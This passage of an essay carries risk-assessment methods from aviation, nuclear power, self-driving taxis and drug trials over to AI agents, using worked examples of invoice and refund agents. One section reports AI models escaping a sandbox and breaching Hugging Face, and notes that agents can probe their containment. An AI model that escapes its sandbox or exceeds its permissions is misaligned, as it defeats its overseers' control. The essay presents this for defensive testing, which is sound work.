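The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the tail, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause that movement in a real flight. A faulty sensor also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the crews had to deal with several apparent problems at once. A congressional investigation later reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

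Boeing's assumption about pilots had some basis. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric controls for the tail and landed safely. But even if 99 crews out of 100 coped, a sensor that gave a false reading once in 100,000 hours, as in the fault tree above, would still lead to a crash every 10 million hours. That is 100 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure.

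Boeing made the aircraft safer mainly by limiting what MCAS could do. The revised software compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and weakly enough that the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back.

In 2020 Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA also tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all, but it still thinks calculating the probability of crew errors isn't feasible. Manufacturers may assume that pilots will respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. A company that relies on a clerk to catch an AI agent's mistakes makes a similar assumption, and should test that assumption under the distractions the clerk will face.

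### From a power cut to a meltdown

Nuclear engineers use fault trees too, but usually combine them with event trees, which start from an initial problem and work forwards. The full method is called probabilistic risk assessment. Its first large application to nuclear power was a 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT.

An event tree for a reactor might start with the loss of power from the grid. A reactor that has shut down still produces heat, so its cooling has to continue. Suppose that:

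- The plant loses grid power once every 25 years, or 0.04 times a year.
- It has two emergency generators, each with a 5% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.0025.
- A steam-driven pump can then cool the reactor until its batteries run out, but it has a 5% chance of failing.
- If the pump works, there is a 20% chance that nobody restores power before the batteries run out.

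| What happens | Calculation | Frequency per year | Core damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 0.04 × 0.9975 | 0.0399 | No |
| Generators fail, pump works, power returns in time | 0.04 × 0.0025 × 0.95 × 0.8 | 0.000076 | No |
| Generators fail, pump works, power returns too late | 0.04 × 0.0025 × 0.95 × 0.2 | 0.000019 | Yes |
| Generators and pump fail | 0.04 × 0.0025 × 0.05 | 0.000005 | Yes |

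The two sequences that damage the core have a combined frequency of 0.000024 a year, or about once in 42,000 years. Engineers repeat the calculation for pipe breaks, fires and other initiating events, then add the results to get the plant's core damage frequency.

In 1986 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that nuclear accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face. In practice, it uses benchmarks that are easier to calculate. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a large early release of radioactive material less than once in 100,000 years.

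The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Five have had severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the NRC's benchmark. This record is not a fair test of the estimate for any particular plant, because designs and regulations vary so much. The three Fukushima reactors also failed because of the same earthquake and tsunami, so five overstates the number of independent accidents.

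### What the estimates missed

In 1978 a review panel concluded that Rasmussen's study had greatly understated its uncertainty, but still recommended using the method more widely. The study had identified small leaks and operator mistakes as major sources of risk, while regulators were concentrating on the sudden break of a very large pipe.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 supported both judgements. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps, which were working. About half the core melted. Early assessments had mostly modelled operators who failed to do something necessary, and were much weaker at modelling operators who misunderstood the situation and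 turned off a working safety system.

At Fukushima in March 2011, an earthquake cut the grid connection and the emergency generators started as planned. The plant's owner had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that arrived was about 14 metres high. It flooded most of the generators and the electrical equipment needed to distribute their power.

Suppose the reactor in the event tree faces a flood like this once in 1,000 years. The flood disables both generators and prevents anyone from restoring power in time, so core damage is nearly certain even if the steam-driven pump runs for a while. This adds about 0.001 a year to the core damage frequency, roughly 40 times the original estimate. The engineers' arithmetic was correct, but their estimate was far too low because they had left out the flood.

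### Three attempts to use these methods for AI

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed more than 100 techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selected ten for AI companies. They did not estimate the risks themselves. They most strongly recommend classifying risks systematically, collecting structured forecasts from experts, and ranking risks by likelihood and severity.

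Koessler and Schuett left out fault trees and event trees as separate techniques. These trees reduce a complicated situation to a chain of yes-or-no events, whereas a catastrophe involving AI might depend on competition between companies, political decisions and feedback between them. They recommended a simpler relative, the bow tie diagram, which shows an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with safeguards on both sides. They also left out techniques for making people perform routine tasks reliably, because in 2023 they saw no routine task at an AI company where a mistake could cause a catastrophe. They advised reconsidering this if employees had to oversee a dangerous AI system, which seems much more likely now.

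Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, tried to keep the numbers. Assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, specialist knowledge and access to the world, as well as the parts of society it could harm. For each item, they imagine it at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and write down how harm could follow. They then break each scenario into steps, for example:

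P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse).

They place the result in one of nine likelihood bands, most of which cover a factor of ten, and one of six severity levels. A table converts the two into a risk level from 0 to 9. The assessment produces a report card, a chart of how many scenarios fall at each likelihood and severity, and a log of the reasoning behind each estimate.

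The log may be the most useful of the three, because someone else can check the assumptions. The numbers are rough. If assessors can only narrow the probability of each of three steps to between one in 10 and one in 100, the combined probability could be anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in a million. The headline score is the highest risk level in any scenario. This prevents a serious danger from being averaged away, but it means that a more imaginative team will tend to give the same system a worse score. When Wisakanto and colleagues published the framework, its spreadsheet was still an early version in initial user testing.

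Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, for systems that can become dangerous without any part breaking. It doesn't calculate probabilities. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive. For each instruction a controller can give, they ask how it could cause harm if it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. Then they look for reasons the instruction might go wrong in these ways. In an aircraft braking example that Koessler and Schuett describe, wheel-speed signals can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working normally, which could cause two braking controllers to misjudge what the wheels are doing.

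For the invoice agent from earlier sections, one instruction to examine would be the clerk's approval of a payment:

- **Missing:** the clerk is on holiday, and the software treats silence as consent.
- **Wrong:** the clerk sees only the agent's summary, which repeats the agent's mistake.
- **Badly timed:** the request reaches the clerk after the bank has sent the money.
- **Too long:** the clerk approves a supplier once, and the approval still applies after the supplier's bank details change.

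None of these requires an estimate of how intelligent the agent is. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to an agent doing research inside an AI company and listed unsafe instructions, with scenarios that could lead to some of them. Mylius also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects; finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. It is less clear that STPA is better than other methods. Its inventors report that it finds more causes of accidents, but Koessler and Schuett note that it may only find different ones, and advise using it alongside other techniques.

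### An agent has no parts with known failure rates

Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and cables, and look up how often each fails. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can do this with a neural network. Aviation's approach to software would also be hard to apply, because developers train a model instead of writing each part of it to meet a requirement.

But the system around the model does have parts. If the invoice agent misreads one invoice in 200, a company with 2,000 invoices a month can expect ten errors. If a separate check catches 90% of them, one wrong payment a month gets through. The company can measure both rates in a trial without knowing how the model works internally. A trial works for common errors in familiar conditions, but it can't establish a one-in-a-million rate, and the company would have to repeat it after changing the model.

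A more serious difficulty is that an AI agent can look for a way around the barriers that contain it, which a component of a power plant does not do. When OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox and breached Hugging Face, the chance that the sandbox would fail depended partly on how good the models were at breaking out. A barrier that has held a hundred weaker models may not hold a stronger one. When an agent's general ability improves, that is a good reason to test the barriers again, even if its job and permissions have not changed.

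### Copies make the same mistakes

Suppose the company uses another copy of the same model to check the agent's invoices. In a trial, the copy catches 90% of planted errors. But it tends to misread the same invoices as the agent, so it catches only 40% of the agent's own errors. Six wrong payments a month would then get through, instead of the one expected from the trial. This is the two-sensor problem again, and a third copy might agree with the first two.

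Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A safeguard that fails for different reasons, such as a fixed limit on payments to new bank accounts, would be better.

Correlation also affects how bad the worst day could be. If an agent makes a serious error once in a million runs and its customers run it 10 million times a day, they can expect about ten such errors a day. If the errors all have the same trigger, there might be none for 100 days and then 1,000 in an afternoon. The average is the same, but 1,000 errors at once could be much harder to recover from. Wisakanto and colleagues call methods for modelling correlated failures across AI systems a crucial gap in current research.

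### Storms and thieves

Multiplying average failure rates is a poor way to estimate the risk from someone who can look for weaknesses and arrange for several safeguards to fail together. A storm is no more likely to cut a reactor's grid connection because its backup generators are broken, but a thief may choose the day when a company's fraud checks are down. The risk of misuse by the agent's own user is also hard to estimate from failure rates, because the agent may work perfectly while doing harm.

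The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission left sabotage out of its 1986 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. For physical security, it instead describes the attackers a plant must be able to resist, including their numbers, weapons and possible help from insiders, and stages mock attacks. AI assessors can do something similar by specifying an attacker's skill, budget and access, and then testing what that attacker could achieve. This is much easier than estimating how often people will attack.

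### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Where nobody has data, assessors can ask experts. Koessler and Schuett recommend the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately and give their reasons. The organisers share the answers without names, and the experts can revise their estimates, usually over two to four rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior person to dominate, and the written reasons can reveal that two people disagree because they have imagined different scenarios.

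The technique usually beats both unstructured discussion and a simple average when experts are estimating known quantities or making short-term forecasts. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of its long-term accuracy, a 30-year forecast about the American mental health profession. The experts correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 scenarios would happen. That is encouraging, but it is very little evidence that experts can distinguish a one-in-10,000 risk from a one-in-a-million risk. Checking estimates of such small probabilities would require tens of thousands of comparable cases.

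Wisakanto and colleagues use a similar process, but after discussion they keep the highest well-justified estimate instead of requiring agreement. They accept that their results are subjective and may not be perfectly reproducible. They argue that companies have to make release decisions anyway, and that an estimate with written reasons is better than an unexplained judgement that a risk seems acceptable.

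That is a reasonable defence of making the estimates, but it doesn't justify treating them like the one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft. Rough numbers are more useful for comparing safeguards. If experts think an outside check would stop nine in ten wrong payments and a second copy of the model would stop only four in ten, the company should probably choose the outside check, even if nobody knows how many wrong payments the agent will attempt.

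## Self-driving cars: assessing a system within stated conditions

Of the things that already need a government permit, a self-driving taxi is probably the closest to an AI agent. It acts without waiting for anyone's approval and can kill someone if it makes a mistake. To get a permit in California, a company has to state the conditions in which its cars will drive and show that the cars are safe enough there, but it doesn't have to show how intelligent they are.

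Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, which includes road type, speed, weather and time of day. A car that drives well on a freeway in clear weather might be dangerous on city streets or in snow, so evidence from one domain doesn't automatically apply to another.

### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation.

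| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches constantly |
| 3 | Drives in stated conditions | Takes over when asked |
| 4 | Drives in stated conditions and can reach a safe stop alone | Nothing, in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

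The levels describe how driver and machine divide the work, not how safe or skilled the car is. A shuttle that circles one car park at walking pace can be level 4, while a car that handles most freeways but sometimes needs a person to take over is level 3. Only level 5 has essentially no limits on its operational design domain. A taxi service doesn't need level 5; Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, operates at level 4.

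A teenager who passes a short road test on a sunny afternoon can usually drive that night in the rain, on roads the examiner has never seen. Examiners can allow this because people carry over most of what they know to new situations. Licensing people therefore relies heavily on general ability, even though the test doesn't measure it. A short test might be enough for self-driving cars too if they carried over their skills as dependably as people do, but so far they don't. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its software to improve how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

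California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles in April 2026. A company must first test with a safety driver, then without one, and then apply to run a commercial service, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles of testing for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles are safe enough. CDLLife reports that the DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet and restrict where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles drive.

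### Why test driving isn't enough

In 2016, two researchers at RAND, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule used earlier for invoices, showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher than that takes

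3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than the human one, they would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing an improvement with 95% confidence, which would take the same fleet around 500 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

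*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model uses a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This hardly matters for the 20% improvement, where the calculation expects about 100 deaths, but it matters a lot for a big improvement. For a car 90% safer than human drivers, RAND's formula requires about 70 million miles, which can't be right, since even a car with no deaths needs 275 million.

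Another objection is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher writing on a system-safety mailing list argues for asking how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. Suppose a car has a death rate of either 0.2 or 2 per 100 million miles, and its design and simulator tests make engineers 90% sure the rate is the lower one. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be about 98% sure. If they had started at 50%, they would have reached only 86%. Fewer miles can therefore be enough, but only if the engineers had good reasons for their initial confidence.

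The 50,000 miles California requires are far too few to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Even with no crashes, they would rule out only crash rates above about one per 17,000 miles, while human drivers have one reported crash per 530,000 miles. The requirement can expose a very unsafe car, but most of the evidence that a car is safe has to come from the safety case.

### Waymo's record

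By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly RAND's figure. They don't pass RAND's test, because they have been in fatal crashes and RAND's calculation counts deaths regardless of fault. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths alone, so it groups them with serious injuries.

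| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

These figures imply that Waymo had about three of the worst crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. The difference is too large to be luck, even with a count as small as three. If Waymo's true rate were half the human one, the chance of three or fewer such crashes would be about one in a billion.

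Comparing the cars fairly with human drivers is harder. Waymo counts its own crashes from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. The human figures come from police records in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo then weights these figures toward the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. Location matters because human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in its San Francisco benchmark as in its Phoenix one.

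People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. But it counts a serious injury in its own crashes only when a police report confirms it, and it can't always get the report.

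The human benchmark includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars. It is a good guide to what happens when Waymo replaces average driving, but a weaker one to whether a Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. The age of the cars doesn't seem to explain much of Waymo's advantage. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models.

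The benchmark also does not adjust for time of day, and neither side's figures include much driving in snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the taxis travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

Waymo produced this comparison itself, but it publishes the data, and its methods have passed peer review. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analyzed federal data independently and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as it added cars. This is strong evidence that Waymo's taxis have been safer than average human drivers on the streets where they operate, but weaker evidence about the next software release, because the totals combine many versions.

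### Closed lanes and school buses

On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from testing or operating driverless cars on the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three taxis had entered a closed construction area near Burlingame, and that another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo had paused its freeway service in May over similar incidents and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, but the problem came back.

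The crash comparison could not have revealed this problem because it excludes freeways and counts only crashes, and Waymo says the construction incidents involved no collisions or injuries. The DMV acted on the hazard without waiting for an injury.

It also left the rest of Waymo's permit unchanged. The taxis still make more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets, where there is good evidence for them. Waymo can return to California's freeways once it shows that its cars detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A single score for how well Waymo drives overall would have been a poor basis for this decision.

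A known fault can be difficult to fix. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the fix worked, since most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. Waymo says it has had no citations for such violations since March 2026.

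At least one of these incidents involved human error. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan, who answered "No". The car then drove past a school bus whose stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Testing only the car's software would not have revealed this kind of failure.

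### Cruise in October 2023

Cruise, a self-driving taxi company owned by General Motors, had a promising record too. In September 2023 it reported that over its first million driverless miles in San Francisco, its cars had crashed less often than human ride-hailing drivers.

On 2 October, a human driver in the city hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and began to pull the car over, which is sensible after most minor crashes because a stopped car in traffic can cause another one. The woman was under the taxi, which dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate concluded that an attentive human driver would have known something was wrong and would not have driven on.

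The taxi was on an ordinary city street, well within its operational design domain. To prevent the accident, someone would have had to ask when pulling over could be dangerous, because listing roads, speeds and weather was not enough.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted sending federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024. A regulator can restrict a company to the conditions its cars handle well only if it can trust what the company reports about the cars.

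### What goes into a safety case

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are ready for the road, and later checks that decision against its crash statistics.

A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that someone can test. For Cruise, one of these might have been that its cars don't make injuries worse after a collision. The argument would be that the cars stop and then pull over so that other vehicles don't hit them. The evidence would include simulations and road tests of cars pulling over. Even if all of this were sound, the claim would fail if the software didn't detect a person trapped under the car before pulling over.

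Safety engineers call a condition like this a defeater. If Cruise had found this one in advance, it could have made its cars stay stopped after any collision in which they might have hit a pedestrian. The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may not look very hard for defeaters. McDermid and colleagues see merit in having a separate team write a "risk case" against the system and giving regulators both documents.

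### A safety case for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle refunds. Its domain could be requests in English for orders from the past 60 days, with a limit of $100 per refund and 200 refunds a day. The overall claim is that the agent is safe enough to do this without a person approving each payment. Part of the safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
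|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds $100 or goes to a new card | Testers send forbidden requests straight to the payment system, which rejects them all | The agent can also issue gift cards |
| Fewer than one routine decision in 200 is wrong | Staff check 600 decisions and find no errors | The shop changes its returns policy or the model |
| Fraud can't cost more than $20,000 before someone notices | The payment system enforces both limits, and staff check the totals each morning | Nobody works at weekends |
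| Staff can stop the agent within ten minutes | They practise doing so every month | The only person with access is on holiday |

The weekend matters because three days of fraud could cost $60,000 by Monday morning. The shop could pay someone to check on Saturdays and Sundays, lower the daily limit or accept the larger loss.

The claims about refund limits would hold even if a fraudster fully controlled the model, as long as the model had no other way to pay people. This makes them much more useful than a claim that the model resists manipulation. The claim about routine decisions does depend on the model, so the shop would have to check another 600 decisions after replacing it.

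The table still leaves out at least one serious hazard. An agent that wrongly turns down honest customers could break consumer law without reaching a payment limit. The shop would need a separate claim about refusals, supported by evidence from a sample of them.

### Khlaaf's proposal

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf proposed using operational design domains for AI more generally. Khlaaf argues that most AI audits examine a system's general properties without specifying where it will be used. General-purpose models have so many possible uses that nobody can assess all their risks at once. Aviation regulators don't try to certify a generic vehicle for every purpose, and Khlaaf thinks starting with the equivalent for AI would be unproductive.

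In this proposal, assessors describe a use under five headings: the field of application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, legally protected characteristics such as race and disability, and the assets at stake. They then look for hazards that arise when these interact. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data doesn't properly represent some groups of patients. When a doctor uses it on a patient who isn't white, it may miss a cancer. Khlaaf rates the severity of this hazard "critical" and its likelihood "probable". The assessors add precautions and rate the hazard again, repeating these steps until they have removed all the risk they consider undesirable.

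Each intended use needs its own assessment, even when several uses share a hazard, because the consequences differ. For example, misreading a photograph matters more in a cancer clinic than in a holiday album.

Khlaaf also distinguishes safety from doing what the designers intended, because a system can cause harm by working exactly as specified. For instance, the shop's agent might correctly apply a returns policy that is unfair to disabled customers.

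The proposal gives assessors a good way to search for hazards but no way to estimate how likely each one is, which Khlaaf regards as an open problem. Two teams could therefore agree on every hazard in the refund agent's domain and still disagree about whether to deploy the agent.

### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues call the assessment of a system in its context of use "downstream" safety. For example, a humanoid robot working in a care home needs strict limits on how hard it can press against a frail person. If the same robot works in a factory, the most important precaution may be a way for maintenance workers to switch it off before they come near. An assessor who knew only the robot's abilities couldn't choose between these precautions.

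"Upstream" safety is the safety of a general model before anyone has chosen a use for it. AI companies test whether a model could carry out cyberattacks, escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. They also try to talk it into breaking its rules, known as jailbreaking. McDermid and colleagues note that jailbreak success rates in the tens of percent look very high compared with the one-in-a-million failure rates expected in safety-critical industries, but that how much they matter depends on what the model is used for.

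Downstream assessment works well for harms that depend on what a particular product can reach, but badly for harms that come from knowledge the model carries into every product, or from someone stealing the model and using it elsewhere. If customers could talk the refund agent into an undeserved refund half the time, each success would cost the shop at most $100, and the daily limit would cap the total. If the underlying model could also help design a biological weapon, the same weakness might be catastrophic, and the shop's payment limits would not prevent the harm.

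McDermid and colleagues want to connect the two by having upstream testers identify general ways in which a model fails, and downstream assessors work out what each failure could lead to in their setting. For example, models often do worse on material that differs from their training data, so assessors of a self-driving car moving from France to Germany would check whether the road signs differ in meaning or size. This is still mostly a research proposal, and McDermid and colleagues think people could not do the work by hand at the scale of general-purpose AI.

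### Does a general agent have a boundary?

The main objection to this approach is that a general-purpose agent has no natural operational design domain. Streets and weather limit what a car will encounter, but a customer can type anything into a chat window. The same agent can handle refunds and write contracts, and approving it for refunds provides very little evidence of how well it writes contracts. Separate assessments for every use could also cost more than the agent saves. McDermid and colleagues report a similar difficulty with an electric car motor, which was harder to assess for every possible arrangement of motors and wheels than in one actual design.

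Evidence gathered under one set of conditions can partly carry over to another. According to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, California lets truck companies count up to 400,000 of their 500,000 test miles from other places if the operational design domain was comparable and they have equivalent safety data. They must drive the other 100,000 on California's public roads. By the same reasoning, a shoe shop could reuse much of its evidence about the agent when it opens a site for coats, but an insurer that wanted the agent to settle injury claims would need almost entirely new evidence.

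The best reply to the objection is that a company can build the boundary itself, by limiting the agent's tools and permissions as a map limits where a self-driving taxi can go. An agent that can only look up orders and issue small refunds can't sign a contract that binds the shop, however good it is at writing one.

How well this works depends on who or what enforces the boundary. Waymo can keep its cars off freeways by never planning a route that uses one. Keeping them out of closed lanes is much harder because the cars have to recognise the closure. In May, Waymo also paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, which they likewise had to recognise. For an AI agent, a payment system can enforce "no more than $100" without the agent's help, but "only refund customers who are telling the truth" depends on the agent's judgement. A safety case shouldn't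 treat that second rule as a boundary.

The Hugging Face breach showed that even limits outside the model need testing. The shop should give a capable model the agent's exact permissions in a copy of the shop's systems, tell it to move money by any means, and see whether it succeeds. If the model succeeds, the shop will know before any customer does that its safety case is wrong.

This approach suits an agent with one job, but it works much less well for a browser agent like Comet. People use such products for tasks that nobody listed in advance, and tight permissions would make them much less useful. A user can still give one a payment card with a $50 limit, which caps how much money it can waste but doesn't restrict what it might say in an email.

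## Medicines and uplift trials: measuring what the product changes

Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century, although researchers still don't fully understand how it works. Regulators can approve a medicine like this because they judge it mainly by comparing people who take it with similar people who don't. Nobody fully understands how a large AI model works either, and some researchers now test AI in much the same way. They measure its uplift, the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and without it.

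### How a medicine gets approved

In the United States, a company usually tests a new medicine in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give it to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, typically in 300 to 3,000 patients.

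Researchers normally decide at random who gets the medicine, because people who choose a treatment may differ from those who don't. For years, many doctors thought that taking hormones after menopause protected women from heart attacks, because women who took them had fewer heart attacks than women who didn't. But these women also tended to be healthier and better off. When a large American trial randomly assigned women to a common combination of hormones or a placebo, the hormone group had slightly more heart attacks.

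Researchers also have to say in advance which outcome, or endpoint, will decide whether the medicine worked. Suppose a medicine is useless and they measure 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one will look like a success is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Regulators approve a medicine for a stated use, such as treating high blood pressure in adults, much as a self-driving taxi's permit covers stated roads and weather. Monitoring continues after approval because rare harms usually come to light only once far more people take the medicine than took part in the trial. By the 3/n rule, a trial of 3,000 people with no cases of liver failure is still compatible with a rate of one in 1,000.

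In August 1998, American regulators approved RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in babies. By the following July, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage in vaccinated babies, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Later estimates put the risk at about one in 10,000. The makers of the next two vaccines against the virus each ran a trial with more than 60,000 babies to check for the same problem.

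### Experienced developers with early-2025 tools

Several early experiments suggested that AI made programmers much faster, but many of them used artificial exercises. Others counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can go up without anyone getting more done. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial for METR that avoided both problems. They asked 16 developers to list real jobs, such as fixing bugs, on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Only then did they decide at random, job by job, whether the developer could use AI. The measure was

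S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

Over 246 tasks of about two hours each, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Beforehand they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had forecast reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The result applies to the tools of February to June 2025, mainly a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The setting was also hard for AI, because the projects had strict standards and people who know a project well already work much faster than newcomers, so they have less to gain from help. Becker and colleagues say the result does not rule out AI being useful elsewhere, or later models speeding up the same developers.

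Even for those tools, the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, and it covers only the uncertainty within this one trial. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that if results varied between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics, repeat trials could find anything from a 55% reduction in time to a 193% increase, and the probability of a slowdown would be between 66% and 79%. The more lasting finding is probably that the 16 developers misjudged their own speed, so a survey of them would have reported a large benefit from AI.

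### Why METR couldn't simply repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. But in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), METR's researchers concluded that the data gave an unreliable signal.

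Many developers had come to like AI so much that they did not want to do half their work without it. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part withheld some tasks from the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take four hours by hand. AI cuts three of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the rest, so it reduces the total from 40 hours to 31, a saving of about 22%. If the developer keeps those three jobs out of the trial, the trial will find no saving.

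*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses METR's data and supports this explanation. It estimates a 6% speed-up overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR thinks its figures probably understate the benefit, though it can't tell by how much. Tasks had also become difficult to time, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy, or ran several agents at once.

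People also change what they do when they have AI, so the size of the uplift depends on which tasks researchers count. Suppose an analyst used to spend seven hours a day on reports and one hour making a single chart. AI makes charts ten times faster but doesn't help with reports. The old day's work now takes 7.1 hours, a speed-up of 1.13. But because charts are now so quick, the analyst switches to six hours on reports and two hours making 20 charts. The new day's work would have taken 26 hours without AI, which looks like a speed-up of 3.25. The gain in value should lie between the two figures, because the twentieth chart is worth less than the first. METR (2026) expects the gain in value to fall between the two kinds of speed-up in general.

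Counting output can therefore make AI look more useful than it is. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. According to a summary in METR's *Notas de investigación*, Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase makes it plausible that coding agents alone have more than doubled the productivity of the company's individual researchers.

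### Fable 5 against Opus 4.6

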